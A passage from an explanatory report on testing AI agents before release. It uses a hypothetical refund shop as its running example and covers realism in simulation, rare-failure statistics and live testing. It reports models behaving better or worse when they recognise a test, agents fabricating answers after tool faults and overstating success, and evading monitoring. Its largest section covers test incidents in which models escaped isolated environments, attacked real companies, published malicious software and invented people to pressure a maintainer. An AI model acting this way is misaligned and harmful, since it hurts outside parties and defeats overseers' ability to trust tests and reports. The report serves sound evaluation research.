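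Customers as a group may also change their behaviour once they know that a program answers. They may write less, ask for a person, or try claims they would not have made to an employee. OpenAI acknowledges that users may adapt to a new model, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show how well the method would work if a model's abilities changed suddenly. The GPT-5 models replaced one another in a product that people already used. Switching from staff to an agent is probably a bigger change, so the shop should expect larger errors.

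### When the agent recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read complete trajectories and labelled each one as real use or a test. Monitors searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Monitors also searched for any reasoning about how people were overseeing the model.

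| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The model often relied on obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations it labelled as tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. Replayed conversations looked much more like real use. The model labelled 5.1% of them as tests, and the other two rates were also within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations.

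A test predicts an agent's behaviour only if the agent acts the same way when it isn't being tested. Suppose the refund agent waits for the customer's agreement when it suspects a test but skips this step when the customer seems real. The shop could run 10,000 artificial cases and still not know how often the agent skips the step with real customers. An agent trained on synthetic data might learn to tell artificial customers from real ones especially easily, since all its practice customers were artificial.

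There is some evidence that awareness of being tested makes models look better than they are. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed patterns inside the model that were linked to fake or suspicious content, it mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one artificial task, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

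Awareness can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared agents' responses to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling them they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what it measured had a large effect, in opposite directions for correct and false descriptions. The gap was largest for the models that most often misidentified the test's purpose. An agent might, for example, ignore a warning because it thinks the test measures whether it finishes the task. The shop therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always a little worse than the test result.

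Developers often report how frequently models are aware of being tested without measuring how that awareness changes their behavior. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, uses Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit conversations, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that the company gave almost no estimate of how these choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done. This uncertainty has already prevented one outside assessment. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

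Tests of ability have a related problem. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised a public test of web research and decrypted the answers. In those cases, a correct answer was not evidence that the model could do the research.

### Cues in the task and cues in the environment

An agent can recognise a test from its task or its environment. The task might involve a customer who demands a refund of $100.01, one cent above the limit. The environment might contain an order numbered 12345 or a payment system that always replies instantly.

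The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a way to examine the tasks and the environment separately. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) started with records of the institute's staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model summarised the task in each record, and the researchers ran the same tasks in their artificial test environment, where another model played the user and the tools. Since the tasks matched, any remaining difference between the records and the test runs had to come from the environment.

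When the models compared a real record with an artificial one, most did worse than chance at picking out the test. The best, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But when the researchers used the same realistic environment for unusual tasks that gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research, the models could again tell the tests from real use.

Souly and colleagues argue that cues in the task may be unavoidable, because some dangerous situations seldom or never arise in current use. Such cues matter less if the same tasks occur in real use, because the agent would be equally suspicious there. Some real customers claim refunds just above the limit, for example. But if a tenth of the shop's test cases are like this and only one in 1,000 real cases is, the agent will be suspicious much more often in the test.

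The shop can copy the institute's method by recreating 100 real refund cases in its test system and asking the agent's underlying model which version of each is the test. If the model can pick out the test versions, its explanations may show what to fix, although such explanations are not always reliable.

### How far tests can be made more realistic

In Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for alignment tests, an auditor model invents a situation and simulates the user and the tools for the model being tested. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) evaluates two ways to make these tests more convincing.

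The first is critique refinement. Before each step, the auditor drafts four versions of its next message or tool reply. A copy of the tested model criticises each draft and explains what would make it look more like real use, and the auditor revises it. After two rounds, the copy compares the results in pairs, and the test continues with the winner. To measure realism, the researchers showed the tested model one record from a test and one from real use, and counted how often it ranked the test as more realistic. A rate of 50% would mean that the two were equally convincing:

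| Model | Ordinary test | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The second method, DISH, applies to coding agents. It runs the model inside the real software that connects it to its tools, such as Claude Code, so the instructions and tool descriptions match those in real use. This raised Sonnet 4.6's rate from 9% to 21% and GPT-5.5's from 0.1% to 3%. The gains for the other three models were too small to distinguish from chance. Using both methods together gave the highest rates.

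Despite these improvements, the models still recognised most of the tests, and unusual tasks explain only part of this. When Ahlqvist and colleagues recreated 50 ordinary Claude Code sessions, neither method alone got the rate for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 above 20%. The best model in the institute's experiment was much worse at telling such pairs apart. Newer models may be better at it, but the experiments also used different records and instructions.

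The results changed when the tests were more realistic. In the ordinary tests, the harmful part of a request was often obvious and Sonnet 4.6 refused, but it complied more often in the realistic tests, where the harm was part of routine work. Opus 4.8 more often claimed to have taken actions it had not taken, and more often skipped required approvals, which is the kind of failure that worries the refund shop. GPT-5.5 misbehaved less, because the realistic tests seldom contained the extreme situations that had provoked it.

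As the auditor made its messages more natural, it also drifted from what the test was supposed to examine. With GPT-5.5, the score for keeping to the original instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1. In a refund test, the simulated customer could similarly become so reasonable that she never pressed for an improper refund, and the test would no longer check how the agent handles one.

None of these measurements can show whether an agent privately suspects a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat what a model says unprompted as a lower bound on its awareness, and its success when asked directly as closer to an upper bound. Another proposal, which Cam (2026) makes in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, is to remove descriptions of specific tests and oversight methods from training data so that models have less information for recognizing a test. Cam so far supports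 this idea mainly with conceptual arguments.

### Which records a developer can use

Replay depends on private conversations, so privacy limits the sample. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and removed identifying information automatically. For the ChatGPT forecasts, they also left out business accounts, Codex, and all conversations with attached files, so those forecasts apply best to the kinds of conversation that remained.

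For the shop, a similar rule on attachments would remove every customer who sent a photo of a cracked kettle. Removing personal details can also break the replay. If the shop replaces a customer's name and order number in the conversation but not in the copied database, the lookup will fail, so it has to make the same substitutions in both. The shop should also check whether customers who refuse the use of their data have different kinds of problems from those who agree.

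Outside evaluators usually have no access to such records. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. OpenAI's models continued about 100,000 of these conversations. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the forecast rates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent private data. That is a good result for such old conversations, most of which are very short. However, Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents than for the rest.

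They call for public records of long sessions in which agents use tools. Some exist for programming. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions, some from the public collection SWE-chat. The study found severe cases of agents overstating their success in about 2% of sessions, and evading monitoring was about as common.

A new product has no records of its own, and the best substitute is usually a record of people doing the same work. The shop's conversations with staff would show what customers ask for, how they write, and how experienced employees settle cases that the written policy doesn't cover. Only real use of the agent can show how customers respond to it, or what happens with a feature that staff never offered, such as an instant refund at three in the morning.

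## How are rare failures found, and how many trials are enough?

Suppose the refund agent pays twice on one refund in every 2,000. A shop that handles 10,000 refunds a month would lose money this way about five times a month, but a test of 500 representative cases would have a 78% chance of missing the problem. Testers need to find such failures so that developers can fix them, and to estimate how often they will happen in real use. Testing cases that are likely to cause trouble is the best way to find failures, but to estimate their frequency, testers need cases in the proportions that occur in real use, or a way to correct for the difference.

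A test set chosen for difficulty can be excellent for finding failures and still give a false picture of how often they occur. In this invented comparison of two refund agents, half of the test cases are difficult, but only 1% of real cases are:

| Failure rate | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Difficult cases | 20% | 10% |
| Test set, half difficult | 10.05% | 5.25% |
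| Real use, 1% difficult | 0.30% | 0.60% |

The test overstates both agents' real failure rates and makes the worse agent look better. This is one reason difficult prompts were a poor guide to changes in ChatGPT's behaviour when Williams and colleagues compared them with a random sample of conversations.

### Lists built from incidents and expert knowledge

The easiest failures to find are those that have already happened. The shop can turn each complaint, disputed card payment and correction made by staff into a test case with a starting database, a customer's message and a correct outcome. Experts can add problems that haven't happened yet. A payments engineer would know that a refund can go through without a confirmation, and experienced staff would know which customers tend to dispute a delivery date.

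Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built such a list from public records. They collected 57,240 discussion threads from open-source projects that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and used a language model to sort the threads by the type and duration of the failure. About 14,800 threads described failures, and 70% of those failures were explicit error messages. The researchers then injected faults in the same proportions while agents worked on 25 tasks. The agents' average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Under these faults, a model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger share of its score than one with 20 billion.

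The fall of 60% is not a forecast for real use, because people mostly report faults that persist and that others can reproduce. In this list, 91% of the faults were permanent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a very different mixture, in which 90% of the faults are timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network failures, and only 5% are incomplete replies. An agent that handles one mixture well might handle the other badly. The shop can use the published lists to find faults it hadn't thought of, but it needs its own system logs to work out the proportion of each.

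### Combinations of conditions

An agent may handle a gift card and a timeout correctly when they occur separately, but fail when both occur in the same case. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) therefore tests combinations. It pairs two levels of injected faults with three levels of change to the request, such as different wording or a correction halfway through, and runs each task twice under each of the six combinations.

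The number of combinations grows quickly. Four conditions with three settings each already give 81. Software testers often cover every pair of settings instead, which takes only nine cases here:

| Payment | Days since delivery | Claim | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | 10 | $40 | None |
| Card | 30 | $100 | Refund times out after the money has moved |
| Card | 31 | $101 | Order lookup leaves out an item |
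| Gift card | 10 | $100 | Order lookup leaves out an item |
| Gift card | 30 | $101 | None |
| Gift card | 31 | $40 | Refund times out after the money has moved |
| Card and expired gift card | 10 | $101 | Refund times out after the money has moved |
| Card and expired gift card | 30 | $40 | Order lookup leaves out an item |
| Card and expired gift card | 31 | $100 | None |

Two of the table's three timeout cases don't test the timeout, because a good agent should refuse the claim made after 31 days and pass the $101 claim to a person, without calling the refund tool for either. Only the card payment case tests it, so the shop would have to add valid gift-card and mixed-payment refunds that time out. Covering every pair of settings can also miss a failure that requires three particular settings together.

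### Injected faults

Testers inject a fault by putting a layer of software between the agent and its tools. The layer intercepts a chosen call and delays it, returns an error or alters the reply. This tests how the environment responds, which is one of the four parts of the sim-to-real gap that Liu and colleagues describe.

For the refund agent, the most important timeout comes after the money has moved, because it can lead to a double payment. A partial reply might list only one of the two kettles in an order. If both arrived cracked, the agent could refund $40 instead of $80 and tell the customer the matter is settled. Contradictory records might show an order's status as "refunded" but the refunded amount as zero. The agent can't know which is right, so it should pass the case to staff.

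Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied what agents do after such faults. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases, a local web server and other tools, and ran each task with up to nine types of fault. Another model compared the final answers with known correct ones. An agent could get the right result, report honestly that it couldn't, or fabricate, which means stating a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. These are some of the results from 2,100 runs:

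| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete but plausible data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Across all the faults, the agents produced correct results in 19% to 68% of runs and fabricated in 6% to 26%. The two best agents, based on DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, recovered almost equally often, but Haiku fabricated in 19.0% of runs and DeepSeek in 5.5%. A shop that compared only success rates would miss this difference. A refund agent that admits it can't read an order leaves work for staff, while one that invents the missing part may send the wrong amount.

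Incomplete data did the most damage because the agents seldom noticed anything wrong. In one run, an agent received half the rows in a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. In a further experiment that supports this explanation, the researchers made the same call fail at the same point and changed only the reply. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the reply contained misleading partial data, and in 16.0% when it stated that the data was unavailable.

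Kaynar and colleagues also tried a monitor that compared the agent's answer with what the tools had returned. It reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% with incomplete data, because an answer based on half of the rows still matches the rows the agent received. Telling the agent never to invent data helped with explicit errors but not with incomplete data. The shop might do better if its order system returned the number of items in each order, so that a missing kettle is easy to detect.

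### What a fault test has to record

Agents behave differently from run to run even when nothing is wrong, so a fault test needs a comparison with fault-free runs. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran 1,920 trials with six models and checked whether each trial ended with the same data as a fault-free run of the same task. Two fault-free runs matched each other only 63.3% of the time, and the rate after a timeout was only slightly lower, at 59.6%. Of the four faults in the study, only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%.

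An agent can also fail even when the final data matches a fault-free run. When a tool returned a plausible but wrong value, agents treated it as a problem in 58.8% of trials, compared with 91.3% when the tool returned an explicit error. The final data matched a fault-free run about as often after a wrong value as after a timeout. The fault changed only what the agent read and left the stored data intact, so an agent could pass this check and still give the user false information. The refund test should therefore check both the order record and what the agent told the customer.

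Testers also need to record whether the fault occurred. In Kraishan's study, the missing tool affected only 71% of its trials, because in the rest the agent never called that tool after the fault became active. In the study by Kaynar and colleagues, the software tried to shorten 307 replies but left 84 unchanged, some because they had only one row. The 38.3% fabrication rate includes those runs, so incomplete data may be more harmful than the figure suggests.

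After a fault, a later tool call may reveal the correct information in time, reveal it only after the agent has acted, or never reveal it (*SSCBench*, 2026). Suppose the first order lookup returns the wrong price. The agent has a chance to correct the mistake if it looks up the order again before paying the refund, but not if it checks only afterward. Two wrong refunds can therefore be evidence of different weaknesses, since one agent may have ignored the correct price while the other checked too late.

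When developers fix a failure, they should test the new version against the same fault. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a tool that records an agent's real tool replies, alters one and runs the agent again. Calls that match the recording get the recorded reply, but once the agent takes a different path, its later calls go to the real tools. For refunds, developers should send those later calls to a copy of the order system instead, as in a replay test. In the paper's tests, the best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77.

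Random faults must also be applied in a way that keeps comparisons fair. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies the chance of a fault at every eligible tool step and uses the same set of random seeds for every system it compares. With a 10% chance per step, a task with two eligible steps has a 19% chance of at least one fault, and a task with ten has a 65% chance. An agent could therefore seem bad at long tasks only because it met more faults.

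### Automated search

Lists and combinations contain only what somebody thought to include. An automated search can go further by using the results of earlier attempts to choose the next ones. It might start with 100 customer messages, run the agent on each, and score each trajectory by how close the agent came to a forbidden action. Offering money before checking the order might score 1, and paying without consent 10. A language model then rewrites the highest-scoring messages, and the process repeats. If the only scores were "paid" and "did not pay", every attempt before the first failure would score the same, and the search would have no basis for choosing which messages to rewrite.

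Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that such searches can find failures too rare to occur in practice and can miss common ones by changing the wrong part of the input. For example, if a slow payment system causes double refunds, a search that only rewrites customer messages will not find the problem.

Staff should therefore rerun each discovered case and decide whether a real customer could produce it. If 50,000 attempts lead to 40 improper payments, the shop has up to 40 problems to examine, but neither the count nor the ratio is an estimate of the real failure rate. A longer search would find more failures in the same agent.

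### The rule of three

To estimate how often a failure occurs, the shop has to return to representative cases. Suppose it runs n of them and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

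For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 500 clean trials, the upper bound is 0.6%, which would still allow 60 failures in 10,000 refunds. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. Proving a driverless car safe takes so many miles for the same reason.

The bound means that an agent with a higher failure rate would pass such a test less than 5% of the time, not that the true rate has a 95% chance of being lower. A good agent can also fail the test. An agent that fails once in 20,000 cases on average is twice as good as the shop requires, but has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. If the shop allows one failure, it needs about 47,000 trials for the same bound. It has to choose the number of trials in advance, or it could keep testing until the result happened to look good.

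Before GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in about 0.003% or more of ChatGPT traffic, the lowest rate they thought they could detect. By the rule of three, ruling out a behaviour at this rate takes about 100,000 replies without it.

### How real testing breaks the assumptions

The rule requires independent trials, but many tests repeat the same cases. The shop could reach 30,000 trials by running 500 cases 60 times each. If one real customer in 1,000 has an expired gift card, there is a 61% chance that none of the 500 cases includes one. An agent that always fails such cases could then pass all 30,000 trials even though its true failure rate is ten times the limit.

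Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give a formula for the uncertainty in an average success rate when testers run each of M cases N times:

variance = (τ² + v/N) / M

Here τ² measures how much the true success rate varies between cases, and v is the average variation between runs of the same case. More runs per case reduce only v/N, while more cases reduce the whole expression. In their simulated example with 20 cases and 20 runs each, the standard error of the average was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as independent cases would have given 2.5 points, making the result look almost three times as precise as it was.

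The trials also have to resemble real use. Thirty thousand simulated conversations without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate in the simulator, but the real rate may be higher for any of the reasons given in earlier sections. Milletarì and Kundu note that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

The grader must also detect the failures. If it catches only half of them, a test of n cases with no detected failures gives an upper bound of about 6/n on the failure rate. The original refund grader can't detect payments without consent, so its clean results can't show how rare those payments are, however many trials the shop runs.

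Finally, the agent and its surroundings have to stay the same. If the shop finds a failure in trial 20,000 and changes the agent, the earlier trials tested a different version, so a strict test has to start over. Real failures can also come in groups. An hour-long payment outage might cause 200 double refunds, even if the previous 30,000 refunds were correct.

### Success many times in a row

*τ-bench* introduced a measure stricter than the success rate, called pass^k, which is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. If each attempt has the same success probability p, pass^k equals pᵏ (*Beyond pass@1*, 2026). An agent with a 90% success rate therefore has a 0.9⁸, or about 43%, chance of succeeding in all of eight attempts.

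If testers run a task n times and count c successes, they can estimate pass^k from the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. With nine successes in ten runs, 9 of the 45 possible groups of eight leave out the failed run, so the estimate of pass^8 is 20%. Raising the observed 90% to the eighth power would give 43%, but Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut overestimates pass^8 on average. Ten runs of one task are too few for a useful estimate with either method, so testers average the results over many tasks.

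The average pass^8 over all tasks depends on how failures are distributed among them. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of all runs. If every task has a 90% success rate, pass^8 is 43%. If the agent always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth, pass^8 is 90%. The shop could then send that one type of case to staff and rely on the agent for the others.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) found large differences of this kind by running models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of all runs and had a pass^20 of 47.5%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^20 would have been only about 0.03%, so it must have been very reliable at some tasks and poor at others. Kimi-K3's success rate across all runs was 9 points lower, at 57.4%, but its pass^20 was just 17.6%. Qwen3.8-27B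 solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time. For refunds, the chance of at least one success would be a misleading measure, because an earlier failed attempt may already have sent money.

If the shop draws eight different customers' cases at random and the agent's average success rate is 90%, the chance that it handles all eight correctly is 43%, however the failures are spread among the types of case. To have a 95% chance of handling 1,000 customers in a row correctly, the agent would have to fail less than once in about 19,500 cases.

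### Importance sampling

The shop can sometimes avoid huge samples by testing a rare situation more often than it really occurs and correcting for this afterwards. This is importance sampling. If p(x) is the probability of case x in real use and q(x) is its probability in the test, each failure counts with the weight p(x)/q(x):

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ fᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here fᵢ is 1 if the agent failed case i and 0 if it succeeded.

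Suppose expired gift cards occur in one real case in 1,000, and the shop uses them for half of a 1,000-case test. Each gift-card failure gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If the agent fails 150 of the 500 gift-card cases and none of the others, its estimated failure rate in real use is 150 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.03%. With the margin of error, the range is about 0.026% to 0.034%. A random sample would need roughly 700,000 cases to measure this kind of failure as precisely.

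The gain applies only to the situation the shop chose to test more often. Each of the 500 ordinary cases has a weight of about 2, so a single failure among them would add 0.2 percentage points to the estimated failure rate, far more than all 150 gift-card failures together. Even with no failures in those 500 cases, the rule of three means their true failure rate could be as high as 0.6%.

The method also needs a reliable figure for how often the situation occurs. If expired gift cards really occur once in 300 cases, the estimate is too low by a factor of more than three. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that earlier researchers working on self-driving cars used importance sampling in simulation but had difficulty modelling how often real situations arise. Cases from an automated search are especially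 hard to use, because nobody knows how likely a customer is to write a particular message.

### Forecasting from the worst observed cases

Jones and colleagues propose a way to estimate the risk across many more requests than a test includes. They run each request many times and measure how often it leads to the unwanted behaviour, because a request that looks safe in one attempt might fail once in 1,000. They then use the highest failure probabilities in the test to estimate the highest one in a much larger sample.

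Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one request in n exceeds. The researchers convert it to the score −log(−log Q(n)). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts that for many distributions this score rises linearly with log n. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

For example, suppose that one refund case in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of failing, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 6.91 and 4.61, so the value fell by a third when the number of cases grew tenfold. If this pattern continues, the next two values are 3.07 and 2.05. The worst case in 10,000 would then fail about 4.6% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

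In the main experiments, the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models for instructions on making dangerous substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the worst ones. Such forecasts are useful as a warning, but a factor of ten is a large error for a shop that wants to predict its losses.

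The method takes more computation with agents. In most of these experiments, the researchers could read the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the model. A refund agent's failure depends on a whole sequence of actions, so the shop would have to run each case many times. A smaller experiment did use repeated runs, with 100 or 500 answers to each request. Its forecasts correctly predicted, in 75% of cases, whether the worst request would succeed more than half of the time.

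The method also assumes that later cases come from the same source as the tested ones, and that the test is large enough to show how the worst cases behave. If none of the tested cases includes an expired gift card, the ten worst cannot show that the agent always fails such cases. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on at most 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested, so their results provide little evidence about longer extrapolations.

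### Stretching a real sample with simulation

For failures that aren't so rare, paired trials can combine a large simulated test with a small real one. Badithela and colleagues use an estimator from a method called prediction-powered inference:

estimated real success = average of f over N simulated trials + average of (y − f) over n pairs

Here f is the simulated result and y is the real result, each 1 for success and 0 for failure. The second part corrects for the simulator's average error. The pairs must be drawn at random from the same kinds of cases as the simulated trials. If the shop chose the hardest cases for its real tests, the correction would be the wrong size.

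Suppose the shop tests its agent on disputed claims, which are harder than most. The agent succeeds in 70% of 10,000 simulated trials. The shop also runs 100 other cases both in simulation and in reality, with these results:

| | Succeeds in reality | Fails in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in simulation | 59 | 11 |
| Fails in simulation | 1 | 29 |

In 1% of the pairs the agent succeeds only in reality, and in 11% it succeeds only in simulation, so the average difference is −10 percentage points. The estimate is 70% − 10%, or 60%. The 100 real trials alone give the same figure, but adding the simulation makes the estimate more precise.

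The difference y − f is 1, 0 or −1 in each pair. Its variance is the share of pairs that disagree minus the square of the average difference, or 0.12 − 0.01 = 0.11. The variance of the combined estimate is

0.11/100 + (0.7 × 0.3)/10,000 = 0.001121

With real trials alone, the variance would be (0.6 × 0.4)/n, which equals 0.001121 when n is about 214. The simulation therefore makes 100 real trials as informative as 214 and shrinks the 95% margin of error from 9.6 percentage points to 6.6. Running more simulations would hardly help, because the correction would still depend on 100 pairs. Even with unlimited simulations, the 100 real trials would be only as informative as about 218.

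The benefit disappears when the simulated result poorly predicts the real result of the same case. With success rates of 60% and 70%, this happens when the two results differ in about a quarter of the pairs, because the correction is then as uncertain as the estimate from the real trials alone. In the matched test described earlier, the refund agent succeeded with 92 simulated customers and 80 people. The real results vary less in that test, so less disagreement is enough to remove the benefit. The results differed in 18 of the 100 pairs, and even with 10,000 added simulations, the combined estimate would be only as precise as one from about 96 real trials, slightly worse than using the 100 real trials alone.

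Badithela and colleagues observed the same pattern with a robot arm that moves household objects, using 60 paired trials and hundreds or thousands of extra simulations. When the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, the method needed just over 25% fewer real trials for the same precision. At 0.59 it needed just over 20% fewer, and at about zero there was no reduction. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) has since applied the same estimator to other robot tasks.

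The researchers improved the agreement by running each simulated trial from 20 slightly different starting positions and averaging the scores. The shop could likewise run each simulated case several times to remove some of the chance variation without extra real trials.

Even with pairing, the shop needs a large real sample when failures are very rare. If 100 pairs contain no case in which the agent succeeds in simulation but fails in reality, then by the rule of three, such cases could still make up as much as 3% of the total. To show that the simulator misses a failure in fewer than one in 10,000 cases, the shop would need about 30,000 pairs with no such case.

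## How can an unreleased agent be tested on live systems without doing harm?

In a live test, an unreleased agent acts on real systems or people, so any failure the test reveals has already affected someone. Suppose the shop runs 30,000 real refunds to show that its agent makes double payments on fewer than one in 10,000. If the true rate is one in 2,000, the shop will pay about 15 refunds twice during the test. The shop can choose to accept that loss, but it can't accept harm on behalf of a customer whose valid claim the agent refuses or whose address the agent reveals to someone else.

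Making a test less realistic can reduce the risk of harm, but it raises the same doubts as using a simulator. In 2026, several tests of leading models affected people and organisations that had no part in them. Most of these tests measured hacking skill, and developers run such tests with some of the usual safeguards switched off, so they differ greatly from a refund test. But the testers published detailed accounts of which protections had failed.

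### Models that were told they were offline

In a capture-the-flag test, a model must break into machines on a practice network and find a hidden piece of information. Developers use these tests before release to learn how much a model could help a hacker. In the tests described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But Claude did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

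Anthropic discovered this in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face. A review of 141,006 runs turned up three incidents, in six runs. The review had missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious, as Anthropic reported in September. These are the four incidents:

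| Model | Runs | Effect on outsiders | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's details | The run reached its length limit |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target, and copied user data | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
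| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated company's system | The model recognised the company as real and stopped |

The earliest incident dates from January, so it went unnoticed for about seven months. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection, and the first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't detected the intrusions. Anthropic began the review on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, identified three incidents the next day and notified the organisations on July 27.

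Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Many of those runs may have had no working connection, so this isn't the rate at which the models attack outsiders when online.

### A test with internet access on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models in July 2026. The institute had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download the tools they needed. In 10 of the runs, an agent did something on the live internet that the testers had not approved. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

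In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence that harm resulted, but admits that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on someone's vigilance.

The unsanctioned actions began on July 25. Nobody was watching the runs live. On July 28, the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff ended every run within an hour. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

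Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A live test can change the conditions for the next one, so the usual formulas for the margin of error may not apply.

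### Unintended actions on ordinary websites

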